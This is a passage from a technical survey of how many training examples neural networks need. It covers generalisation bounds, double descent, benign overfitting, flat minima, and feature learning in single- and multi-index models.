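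Part of the excess arises because such proofs add a separate chance of failure for every labelling the network can produce, although networks with similar weights make nearly the same mistakes and so tend to fail together. Turmon and Fine estimated how large these groups of similar networks are. For a perceptron that makes no errors on its training examples, with inputs spread evenly over a cube, they arrived at 5.4d/ε examples. With 50 weights and an error of 10%, that is 2,700, while the corresponding worst-case bound gives 13,900. Their estimate rests on a heuristic from probability theory and on simulations, so it is not a guarantee. It is still well above the typical case in the teacher-student model, where a perceptron with 50 weights that fits all its examples needs only about 310.

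Counting weights can also greatly underestimate the number of examples needed. A classifier that outputs the sign of sin(wx) has only one weight, but it can produce any labelling of any finite number of the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, given the right value of w. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no fixed number of examples is enough for every source of data.

Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, prove that the standard building blocks of neural networks avoid this problem. They require that any set of numbers one can define from the building blocks consists of finitely many points and intervals. The sine fails because it is positive on infinitely many separate intervals, while ReLU, the sigmoid and the attention layers of transformers all pass. For any fixed architecture made of such parts, there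 are constants C and K such that

n ≥ C · (K + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples keep the training error rate within ε of the true one, for all settings of the weights at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The weights may be as large as one likes. K depends on the architecture, and the theorem supplies no usable value for it. The result also excludes networks that grow with the data, and it covers recurrent networks only for a fixed number of steps. Kratsios and colleagues themselves conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse a property for comparing standard architectures.

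### Small weights instead of few weights

The perceptron rule's limit on mistakes depends on the margin, not the number of input coordinates. Similarly, Bartlett showed in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* that a network with any number of hidden units can generalise if its weights are small and its outputs on the training examples are clearly positive or negative.

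A sampling argument explains why the number of examples needed can depend on the size of the weights rather than the number of hidden units. Suppose each hidden unit outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the output weights add up to A. Pick k hidden units at random, each with a probability proportional to the absolute value of its output weight. Give each pick's output the sign of its output weight, average the results and multiply by A. On any input, the expected result equals the full network's output, and the mean squared error is at most A²/k. This bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, so when A is small, a small network can approximate the full one. With A = 2, for example, 400 picks give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, whether the full network has a thousand hidden units or a billion.

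Bartlett turns this into a bound by choosing a margin γ and counting the training examples on which the output has the wrong sign or a size below γ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (share of such examples) + √[(2/n) · (D ln(50en/D) · log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ))]

Here D is a version of the VC dimension that ignores differences in output smaller than about γ. If the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to at most A, and no input coordinate exceeds B in absolute value, then D is of order B²A⁶ (log d)/γ⁴, ignoring other logarithmic factors. This expression doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, and it grows only logarithmically with d, the number of input coordinates.

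The bound is no better than Baum and Haussler's as a practical estimate of how many examples are needed. With D = 100, the square root falls to 0.1 only at about 11 million examples. The bound is more useful as a guide to what training should control. Ordinary training on squared error already pushes outputs away from zero. If the mean squared error against labels of ±1 is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have an output on the wrong side or below 0.5 in size. Bartlett took his result as support for early stopping and weight decay (adding a penalty on the squares of the weights to the loss), which engineers already used.

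Limiting the size of the weights instead of their number has a price, which is a slower rate of learning. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, assume that the inputs follow a standard bell curve and that the labels come from a ReLU network plus random noise. The absolute weights into each unit of the first hidden layer add up to at most 1, and those of the later layers add up to at most v. For one hidden layer, they prove that every training method has, for some network in this class, an expected squared error of at least

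constant · v · √(ln d / n)

where the constant depends on the noise. Halving the squared error thus takes four times as many examples, while ordinary linear regression with many more examples than weights needs only about twice as many. The dimension matters little, since going from 100 input coordinates to 10,000 only doubles the requirement. Earlier upper bounds for networks with such limits on their weights fall at nearly the same rate, so the class as a whole cannot do much better.

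That rate cannot hold indefinitely in a network of fixed size. The proof relies on a set of networks that differ from one another by at least δ, and the size of this set must grow exponentially in 1/δ² as δ shrinks. With only W adjustable weights, there are not enough such networks when δ is small. Once n exceeds roughly W², the familiar error of order W/n is smaller than the error given by that rate. For 10,000 weights, this happens at about 100 million examples.

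### More weights than examples

Linear regression is the easiest place to start explaining how a network can match every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well. Suppose a network with no hidden layer outputs w·x, and each label is β·x plus random noise of variance σ², where β is a fixed list of true weights. The input coordinates are independent and standard normal. If the number of examples n is smaller than the number of weights d, infinitely many choices of w match all n examples exactly.

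Gradient descent converges to one of these exact fits. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so if the network starts at w = 0, its weights are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one exact fit has this form. Every other exact fit equals this one plus a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, so it is longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the loss does not penalise large weights.

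Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives the expected error of this solution for large d. The excess error is the mean squared error on new inputs beyond the unavoidable noise, and here it equals the squared distance between w and β:

for n < d: excess error ≈ (1 − n/d) · ‖β‖² + σ² · n/(d − n)

for n > d: excess error ≈ σ² · d/(n − d)

When n is below d, the minimum-norm solution captures only the part of β that lies in the span of the n training inputs, which on average is a fraction n/d of β's squared length. The rest is missed signal, and the other term is the effect of fitting the noise. The table uses d = 100 and ‖β‖² = σ² = 1. For comparison, its last column shows the result of ridge regression with the best λ, where ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors.

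| Examples | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error, minimum norm | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 9.00 | 9.10 | 0.65 |
| 110 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

(These are large-d values. With exactly 100 coordinates, the minimum-norm error at n = 90 is 10.1.)

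A network that always outputs zero has an excess error of 1. The minimum-norm solution's excess error is above 1 with 50 examples, rises far above 1 with 90, and falls to 1 only with 200.

Suppose a network with d weights fits n examples exactly and another example arrives. To keep fitting the old examples, the weights can move only at right angles to all the old inputs. The part of the new input at right angles to them has a squared length of about d − n. If the old weights miss the new label by r, the smallest correction therefore has a squared length of about r²/(d − n). With 10 examples and 100 weights, the denominator is 90 and the correction is small. With 90 examples, the denominator is 10, so the same label noise makes the squared length of the correction nine times as large. The misses also grow, because the weights already contain noise from earlier labels. Once n exceeds d, no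 exact fit exists and the noise begins to average out.

The noise determines how early extra examples start to increase the error. When the noise variance is at least ‖β‖², they increase it from the beginning until n reaches d. When the variance is smaller, the error first falls, reaching its minimum for n < d at n = d(1 − σ/‖β‖), and then rises. Nakkiran ran 50 trials with d = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the average errors followed the formulas, which give an excess error of 0.19 at 900 examples, about 1.0 at 990 and 0.10 at 1,100. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error for finite samples, so the rise can be confirmed with confidence intervals.

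The same peak is better known as part of double descent, which appears when researchers fix n and add weights. The error falls, climbs to a peak where the network can only just fit its examples, and then falls again. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives the curve for several kinds of input, including one that resembles a neural network. In that case, the inputs pass through a hidden layer with random, fixed weights, and only the output weights are trained. For certain activation functions, the error matches that of linear regression with one coordinate per hidden unit, so the peak comes where the number of examples equals the number of hidden units. Very wide networks trained in the kernel regime, where the hidden units barely change, also behave much like minimum-norm regression on fixed features.

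The peak comes from the training method, not the data. In the table, the error with the best ridge penalty falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.10. Hastie and colleagues show that a well-chosen penalty gives a lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of n to d when all input directions are alike. Choosing the penalty on held-out examples works about as well as knowing the best value in advance.

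### When fitting noise is harmless

When inputs vary equally in all directions, a network that fits noisy labels exactly always loses some accuracy on new inputs. If it has far more weights than examples, the fitted noise does little harm, but the network misses nearly all the signal. If the two numbers are close, the noise causes most of the error. Fitting noise can be harmless only when the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and a little in very many others.

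Peter Bartlett and colleagues identified this case in 2020 and named it benign overfitting. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, restate their conditions. Let the inputs have k strong directions, and let R be the effective number of weak ones, which is the square of their total variance divided by the sum of their squared variances. If the weak directions all have the same variance, R is simply their number. Up to a constant factor, the error from fitting noise is

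σ² · (k/n + n/R)

Overfitting is benign if, as n grows, k/n and n/R go to zero and the total variance of the inputs becomes small compared with n times the variance of the strongest direction.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001. The ratios of strong directions to examples (k/n) and of examples to weak directions (n/R) are then both 0.01, so fitting every noisy label adds around 2% of the noise variance to the network's squared error on new inputs. The network stores the noise as 100,000 tiny weights in directions where new inputs hardly vary. The weak directions also act like a ridge penalty equal to their total variance (10 here), which shrinks the weights in the strong directions by about 1%. The network predicts well only if the true rule depends almost entirely on the strong directions, because it learns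 almost nothing about the weak ones.

This storage is safe only while new inputs vary as little in the weak directions as the training inputs did. Mallinar and colleagues ask what happens when they do not. Suppose the true rule stays the same, but the variance of new inputs is α times as large in the strong directions and β times as large in the weak ones. The error from fitting noise becomes, again up to a constant,

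σ² · (α · k/n + β · n/R)

In the example, a tenfold increase in the weak directions' contribution raises the sum from 0.02 to 0.11. Having ten times as many weak directions with the same total variance would bring it back to 0.02. If the strong directions' contribution rose tenfold instead, the extra weak directions would barely reduce the sum, and only a larger n would help.

A shift in the inputs can also reduce the error, depending on how many weak directions they have. If the strong variance doubles and the weak variance falls to a tenth, the sum changes by k/n − 0.9 · n/R. With 20,000 weak directions the change is negative, so the network does better on the new inputs than on the old ones. With a million, and everything else the same, the change is positive and the network does worse.

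The formula assumes that training and new inputs have the same principal directions. Real images violate this assumption, but Mallinar and colleagues still found the predicted pattern in them. They fitted minimum-norm linear classifiers to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested them on altered copies. Accuracy rose on blurred copies, which have less variance in the weak directions, and fell on noisy copies, which have more.

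They also trained ReLU networks with several layers on artificial data. When the inputs had more coordinates than there were training examples, the networks responded to shifts much as the linear theory predicts. With fewer coordinates than examples, the error rose even under shifts that should be beneficial according to the theory, although less than under the harmful ones. The width of the hidden layers made no difference in either case. Most practical networks have more weights than examples but fewer input coordinates than examples, so the linear theory's prediction that some shifts are beneficial may not hold for them.

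Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop the assumption of shared directions. They prove that the training inputs need many weak directions, but that for the new inputs only the total variance in those directions matters. If that total is no larger than in training, and the shift in the strong directions is bounded, overfitting stays harmless and the error can still fall as 1/n.

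Ridge regression does worse when the new inputs vary strongly in directions where the training inputs varied weakly. Tang and colleagues construct a case where the training inputs have k strong directions of variance 1 and about √n weak ones of variance about 1/√n, while the new inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Suppose the true weights are zero in the weak directions, and the noise variance and ‖β‖² are both 1. With a penalty λ well above √n, ridge regression adds an error of about n/λ² by fitting noise in the weak directions and about λ²/n² by shrinking the strong weights. A larger penalty reduces the first error but increases the second. Their total is smallest at λ = n^(3/4), where it is about 2/√n, or 0.02 with 10,000 examples. Tang and colleagues prove that no choice of λ gives an error of lower order than 1/√n.

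Principal component regression does better here. It uses half the examples to estimate the strong directions and the other half to fit weights in only those directions, leaving all other weights at zero. Its error falls as 1/n even after the shift, as long as the true rule depends only on the strong directions. A direction in which the training inputs vary slightly can cause more error than one in which they don't vary at all, because gradient descent from zero fits noise in the first and leaves the weight at zero in the second.

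### Flat solutions in ReLU networks

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds small weights without an explicit penalty on their size. This is not guaranteed for a ReLU network with a hidden layer, but training with large steps does favour flat minima. Near the bottom of a parabola with curvature c, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, which shrinks the distance only if c is below 2/η. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima where the curvature of the training loss is no more than 2/η in any direction. Researchers call these stable minima, and many have suspected that their flatness is why large networks generalise.

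Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, test the idea on networks with one hidden layer, bounded labels and inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. They find that flatness helps, but only weakly. For every stable minimum whose outputs stay bounded, the gap between training error and true error goes to zero at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), apart from logarithms. For some data sources, however, the largest gap among stable minima shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). With 10 input coordinates, halving the gap may therefore take at least 45 times as many examples, and halving the guaranteed bound takes about four million times as many. For networks trained with weight decay, the corresponding bound falls as n^(−1/4) for any d, so 16 times as many examples are enough to halve it. The comparison proves a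 disadvantage for flat minima only when d is above 7, because otherwise n^(−2/(d+1)) falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4).

The weakness lies near the surface of the ball. A hidden unit that is active on only a few training inputs adds little to the curvature of the loss, so it can have large weights without making the minimum unstable. In high dimensions, the surface has room for exponentially many small caps, each containing few or no examples, and the network can use a separate unit to fit the noise in each. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

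A network with 2,048 hidden units was trained on 512 examples of a linear rule with 10 input coordinates, with added noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active on at most about a tenth of the data, and the mean squared error was 1.105, roughly the variance of the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. Because the two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, they do not show how much each contributed.

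In another experiment, Liang and colleagues varied the number of examples, n, from 32 to 512 and the number of input coordinates from one to five. Without weight decay, the error with five coordinates fell only as about n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times as many examples. With weight decay, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5) for every number of coordinates they tried, so four times as many examples were enough to halve it.

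## How many examples does a hidden layer need to find the features that matter?

Linear regression and very wide networks in the kernel regime fit weights to features that stay fixed during training. A network with a hidden layer can also learn its features, as training turns the hidden units towards the input directions that determine the label. If only one direction matters, feature learning can cut the number of examples needed from hundreds of millions to a few thousand. The reduction a network achieves depends heavily on how it is trained.

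### One direction among a thousand

Most of the theory uses the single-index model. Each input x has d independent standard normal coordinates, and the label is

y = g(θ·x) + noise

where θ is an unknown vector of length 1 and the link function g is some curve. The teacher-student perceptron is the special case where g is the sign function. In a multi-index model, the label depends on a few directions instead of one.

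Once the hidden units point along θ, fitting g is an easy one-variable problem, so the hard part is finding θ. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that about d/ε² examples are enough to find θ to within an error of ε by comparing all directions on a fine grid. But the size of this grid grows exponentially with d, so practical methods must find θ some other way and may need more examples.

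A good test is g(z) = z³ − 3z, the third Hermite polynomial, with d = 1,000 and no noise. The first four Hermite polynomials are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and any two of them are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. The label therefore has no correlation with any linear or quadratic function of the input.

### Fixed features

In the kernel regime, the hidden weights stay so close to their random starting values that training in effect only chooses the coefficients in a weighted sum of fixed functions. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) state in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that if these functions treat all input directions alike, learning a polynomial of degree k takes on the order of d^k examples. For the cubic example, that is a billion, ignoring constants.

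After training on n examples, the model is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, and none of these functions depends on θ. The possible targets for different θ are spread over a space with one dimension for every product of three coordinates, and 1,000 coordinates have about 167 million such products. If θ is equally likely to point in any direction, n fixed functions capture on average at most n/167,000,000 of the target's variance, plus about 0.3%. Capturing half of the variance therefore takes at least 83 million examples. Making the network wider does not help, because the limit comes from the number of examples.

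### The information exponent

Gradient descent that moves the hidden units can do much better, but its success depends on how strongly the label correlates with simple functions of θ·x. The information exponent is the degree of the simplest Hermite polynomial in θ·x that correlates with the label. In symbols, with z = θ·x and Heₖ for the Hermite polynomial of degree k,

information exponent = the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E[y · Heₖ(z)] ≠ 0

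The exponent is 1 for tanh z, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. The cubic's exponent is high because the examples cancel exactly when we multiply each input by its label and average. For positive z, the label is negative below √3 and positive above it, so the first group pulls the average away from θ and the second pulls it towards θ by the same amount. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) uses the same cubic to show that both this average and a second-order version of it can fail completely.

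One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses each example for one step and then discards it. If a hidden unit starts with random weights w of length 1, its overlap with the true direction, m = w·θ, is about 1/√d, or 0.03. The correlation between the cubic of w·x and the cubic of θ·x is m³, or about 0.00003. The pull towards θ is proportional to the slope of this correlation, which is of order m², or 1/d. But the gradient from a single example has length about √d, and almost all of it is noise.

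Averaging n gradients leaves the pull at 1/d and shrinks the noise to √(d/n), so the average has an overlap with θ of about √n/d^1.5. A random vector already has an overlap of 1/√d, so the averaged gradient is useful only once n exceeds d², which is a million here. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this argument, in which an information exponent k above 2 requires d^(k−1) examples. One-pass SGD needs about d examples when the exponent is 1 and about d log d when it is 2.

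The need for this many examples comes from SGD itself, not just from weaknesses in the proofs. Earlier lower bounds covered idealised versions of SGD, with artificial noise or with weights confined to a sphere. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove that ordinary one-pass SGD also needs about d^(k−1) examples, or d if k is 1, up to logarithms. While the pull towards θ is weak, the weights move almost like a random walk, which in 1,000 dimensions has little overlap with any particular direction. The proof assumes that rare, extreme gradients do not dominate training. It covers many architectures, including deep ones, as long as the first layer is linear in the input. Barzilai and Shamir also show that, for some periodic link functions, no number of examples polynomial in d is enough for one-pass SGD on a one-hidden-layer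 network.

Smoothing the loss by averaging it over nearby weight vectors reduces the noise enough that d^(k/2) examples suffice, or about 32,000 for the cubic. This appears to be the lowest number possible for efficient methods that use labels only through averages of y times some function of x. The argument for this limit is partly heuristic, because it treats random sampling error as if it were the worst possible error of the same size.

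### Changing the labels

These methods are slow to find θ because contributions from different examples cancel. Transforming the labels can prevent this. For instance, z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, and is below −2 only when z is below −2. So we can add up the inputs whose labels are above 2, subtract those whose labels are below −2 and ignore the rest.

About 4.6% of the examples qualify, and each adds a positive component along the true direction θ to the sum. After n examples, the sum has a length of about 0.108n along θ, and its other components form a random walk of length √(0.0455nd). The two lengths are equal at n ≈ 3.9d. With d = 1,000, the sum therefore has an overlap of 0.71 with θ after 3,900 examples and 0.95 after 39,000, without any search over directions.

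Cubing the labels also works. It gives more weight to large labels, whose inputs move the sum towards θ, and E[y³z] is 324 instead of zero. But a few extreme labels dominate the sum, so reaching an overlap of 0.71 takes about 110,000 examples. Both methods need a number of examples proportional to d, but their constants differ by a factor of almost 30.

Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent to measure the difficulty that remains after the best possible transformation of the labels. In symbols,

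generative exponent = the smallest information exponent of T(y), over all functions T

Equivalently, the generative exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of Heₖ(z) among examples with the same label y changes with y. For the cubic it is 1, because z must be large and positive when the label is above 2. Damian and colleagues show that a polynomial has a generative exponent of 2 if it is even, meaning g(z) = g(−z), and 1 otherwise. An even function cannot have an exponent of 1, because the sign of z cannot be inferred from the label.

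### Using the same example twice

Ordinary training with squared error does not transform the labels explicitly, but using an example twice has a similar effect. In 2024, Dandi and colleagues noticed this for two gradient steps on the same batch, and Lee and colleagues turned it into a guarantee for every polynomial link function. Suppose a hidden unit with activation function σ starts with weights w₀ and takes two steps of size η on one example. If the output weights are small, the first step gives

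w₁ = w₀ + η · y · σ′(w₀·x) · x

The second step uses the slope of the activation at w₁·x instead of w₀·x, and

w₁·x = w₀·x + η · y · |x|² · σ′(w₀·x)

where |x| is the length of x. Since |x|² is about d, a step size of order 1/d shifts the unit's input on this example by an amount proportional to the label and independent of d. The second step then adds η·y·σ′(w₁·x)·x to the weights. When we expand σ′ around w₀·x, the label appears in its original form and also squared, cubed and so on. The third term, for example, is proportional to y³x. For the cubic target, its average points along θ even if w₀ has no overlap with θ, provided that the average of σ′(u)²σ‴(u) over a standard normal u is not zero.

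A fresh example x′ in the second step would not have this effect. The first step would shift the unit's input by only about η·y·(x·x′), and x·x′ is typically about √d, or 32 instead of 1,000. The shift would also depend on the old example's label, which is unrelated to the new example's label.

Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the third Hermite polynomial. With 16,384 gradient steps on the same examples, the test error became small once the number of examples n was roughly proportional to the input dimension d. One-pass training did not even find a direction that noticeably overlapped with the target direction when n was of order d². Their theorem covers a more controlled procedure that trains the hidden layer before the output weights, uses polynomial activations, and draws a new batch after every two steps. This procedure uses on the order of d examples,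 up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial.

| Method for the cubic target | Order of n | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| One-pass SGD | d² | 1,000,000 |
| Smoothed loss, unchanged labels | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Transformed labels or reused examples | d | 1,000 |

(All entries leave out constants and logarithms.)

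Reusing examples helps only if the steps are large enough. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025), the cubed-label term has a weight proportional to (ηd)². With ηd = 0.01 this weight is 0.0001, while the ordinary pull towards θ is of order 1/d, or 0.001. Ignoring constants, the cubed labels are then too weak to matter, and training needs as many examples as one-pass SGD.

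Tsiolis and colleagues also get part of the benefit without reusing examples. They update the output weight first, with a large step, and then the hidden weights. The first update makes the output weight depend on the label, so the hidden-weight update contains the label squared. For the cubic target, the squared label has an information exponent of 2, which reduces the number of examples needed to about d log d.

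### Targets that stay hard

Some link functions have a generative exponent above 2, so no transformation makes their direction easy to find. For example, z²e^(−z²) has an exponent of 4. Damian and colleagues show that efficient algorithms need about d^(s/2) examples for a generative exponent of s, or about d if s is below 2. With s = 4 and d = 1,000, they need about a million examples, although brute force needs only a number proportional to d.

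This lower bound is proven for algorithms that learn about the data only through noisy averages. For efficient algorithms in general, it depends on a conjecture about low-degree polynomials that applies only when the problem is somewhat robust to noise. For certain periodic link functions without noise, algorithms based on lattice reduction need fewer examples than the bound.

Damian and colleagues matched their lower bound with a specialised algorithm, but it was unclear whether training a neural network could do the same. Taking two gradient steps per batch, as Lee and colleagues do, requires d^(s−1) examples when s is above 2, which is a billion when s = 4 and d = 1,000. Chen and colleagues matched the bound with a gradient method for one-hidden-layer networks that perturbs the weights and averages the gradients. It needs d^(s/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, for every s of at least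 2. In their experiments with z²e^(−z²), the required number of examples grew roughly as d², as predicted.

The method can also use fewer examples when θ is sparse. If only k coordinates of θ are nonzero and k is well below √d, about k^s examples are enough. For s = 4 and k = 10, the requirement falls from a million to 10,000, again ignoring constants.

Prior knowledge of where θ lies can also reduce the number of examples needed. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that earlier training has identified a subspace of dimension r that contains θ. If the hidden units start inside this subspace, their initial overlap with θ is about 1/√r instead of 1/√d. For the cubic, one-pass SGD then needs about d^1.5·√r examples. With r = 100, that is around 320,000 instead of a million.

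Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that high generative exponents are rare in practice. Apart from special cases such as parities, functions with high exponents depend on finely tuned cancellations, which a small change to the function usually destroys. High information exponents are fragile in the same way. For example, changing z³ − 3z to z³ − 2.9z adds a linear term, 0.1z, which lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. Symmetry is more robust, and labels that stay the same when z changes sign are common in real problems. Such even functions typically have a generative exponent of 2, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find their direction.

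An even function can still need many examples when its labels are noisy. Defilippis and colleagues consider labels of the form √λ·g(z) plus standard normal noise and let λ become small. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β as the smallest power for which g(z)^β correlates with z² − 1. Brute force needs at most on the order of d/λ examples, while approximate message passing, an efficient method, needs on the order of d/λ^β. For z² the exponent is 1, so both requirements grow at the same rate. For the fourth Hermite polynomial it is 2, so reducing λ by a factor of ten multiplies the requirement of approximate message passing by about 100 and that of brute force by at most about ten.

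### Reusing all the data

Taking two steps per batch does not reduce the number of examples needed for an even target below d log d, because no transformation can lower the target's information exponent to 1. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step, might do better. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the link function z², which the student is given, so it only needs to find θ.

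At first, full-batch training brings no gain, because it still needs about d log d examples when it maximises the correlation between the student's output and the labels. In effect, it looks for the direction in which the average of y·xxᵀ over the examples is largest. The true direction, θ, contributes about 3, since E[z⁴] = 3. But a single example contributes y·|x|²/n along its own direction. With 1,000 coordinates and 4,000 examples, the largest label is typically around 14, so the example with that label contributes about 3.5. Training may then settle on a direction close to that example instead of θ.

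Capping the curve at a maximum value, in both the target and the student, prevents this. Kovačević and colleagues prove that full-batch training can then find a direction that clearly overlaps with the target's using a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d. With squared error and small starting weights, full-batch gradient descent recovers the capped target exactly after about log d steps. At d = 1,000 the logarithm is about 7, so constant factors could easily matter more than the difference in rate.

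Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate such a constant. For the target z² without noise, the best efficient method finds a direction that partly overlaps with the true one once n exceeds 0.5d. A single hidden unit with a smooth version of the ReLU, trained by full-batch gradient descent from a random start, needs about 6.0d examples. With 1,000 coordinates, that is about 6,000 examples instead of 500. Simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 coordinates agree with the predicted threshold.

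The threshold comes from the curvature of the training loss. In the first few steps, gradient descent learns what Montanari and Wang call the easy directions, which affect the gradient from the beginning. The weights stay almost perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of steps. For z², the only direction is hard. Once the gradient becomes small, further progress requires a direction in which the loss curves downwards. Above the threshold, such a direction exists and clearly overlaps with θ, but with fewer examples, random variation in the sample hides it.

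With n = 17.5d and d = 5,000, the training loss fell first while the test loss hardly changed. Later, the hidden unit turned towards θ and the gap between the two losses closed, much like the delayed generalisation seen in networks trained on modular addition. The delay grows as n approaches the threshold from above. Montanari and Wang prove where the downward curvature appears, but only for a fixed number of steps in the limit of large d. They argue heuristically that gradient descent then follows this curvature to the hard directions, and their simulations support this.

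### Several directions at once

If the label depends on several directions, the hidden units must find all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a one-hidden-layer network can do this for a broad class of polynomials. The number of examples it uses grows only slightly faster than d, and its training time grows roughly as d². The result requires the degree of the polynomial and the number of relevant directions to stay fixed as d grows.

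Early in training, each hidden unit behaves as if gradient descent repeatedly multiplied its weights by a matrix estimated from the data. The relevant directions have large eigenvalues in this matrix, and sampling noise adds many smaller ones. Suppose two relevant directions have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.8, and a noise direction has 0.5. After ten multiplications, the component along the weaker relevant direction is about a tenth of the stronger one, and the noise component is less than 1% of the weaker one. After 50, the weaker component is about 70,000 times smaller than the stronger one, and all units point in nearly the same direction. Hidden-layer training must therefore stop after the noise has shrunk but before the weaker relevant direction is lost, and the output weights are fitted afterwards.

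The theorem excludes targets in which some directions become detectable only after the network has found others. It also requires every relevant direction to show up in the matrix after the loss function has transformed the labels. The third Hermite polynomial fails this requirement for squared error and every other loss that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Such a loss transforms the labels by an odd function, which leaves the correlation with z² − 1 at zero. Zhang and colleagues note that one can choose a different loss for such a target, but the right choice may depend on the link function, which is not known in advance.

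### When the network is as wide as its input

The targets so far depend on a small, fixed number of directions. A target with many hidden units has many more unknown weights, so learning it takes correspondingly more examples. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher and a student, each with a number of hidden units proportional to d. With 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units, each network has 500,500 weights. The interesting range of n is of order d², close to the number of weights.

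Let the teacher's output be a sum of terms vⱼσ(wⱼ·x). Its linear part depends only on the sum of the vectors vⱼwⱼ, and its quadratic part only on a symmetric matrix, the sum of vⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ. For d = 1,000, this matrix has 500,500 distinct entries, so on the order of d² examples can be enough to estimate it. The cubic part has 167 million coefficients, far too many to estimate separately. But the vectors wⱼ determine all of these coefficients, so finding each wⱼ would also give the student the cubic part and all higher-order parts. The matrix alone is not enough to identify the individual vectors, since many different sets of vectors give the same matrix.

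Barbier and colleagues predict an abrupt change as n/d² increases. Below a threshold, even the best possible student learns only the combined quantities, and its error falls slowly. Above the threshold, its hidden units line up with individual hidden units of the teacher, and its error falls faster. If the teacher's weights are ±1, the change occurs for almost any activation function. If the weights follow a bell curve, it occurs only if the activation function has components above the quadratic.

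Existing algorithms may not find this better solution. With weights of ±1, Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard random-search method, got stuck at a worse one. With weights drawn from a bell curve, the gradient method Adam sometimes found the better solution, but for some targets the training time grew exponentially with d. An extended version of GAMP, the algorithm that matches the best possible method for perceptrons with real-valued weights, cannot find it because of how the algorithm is constructed. Barbier and colleagues derived their thresholds with non-rigorous methods from physics. For some choices of output weights, the evidence that the problem is hard is also less clear.

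Defilippis and colleagues find a related gap for targets that sum p copies of the same curve, each along a different direction, where p is large but much smaller than d. Brute force needs about p·d examples to tell the directions apart, which is about the number of unknown weights. For even curves, the efficient method needs about p^β·d, where β is again the noise sensitivity exponent. The directions that the student has not yet learned act like noise on the rest. With 100 directions, 1,000 coordinates and β = 2, brute force needs 100,000 examples and the efficient method needs ten million, ignoring constants.

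### What changes when the inputs are not Gaussian

Nearly all of these results assume that the input coordinates are independent and standard normal, so the exponents depend on both the link function and the input distribution. Suppose the target is still z³ − 3z, but every coordinate has a variance of 1.1 instead of 1. The average E[yz] is then 3 × 1.1² − 3 × 1.1, or 0.33, and the information exponent drops from 3 to 1. Averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels now reaches an overlap of 0.71 with about 82,000 examples, without transforming the labels. Based on the exponent for variance 1, one would expect one-pass training to need about a million.

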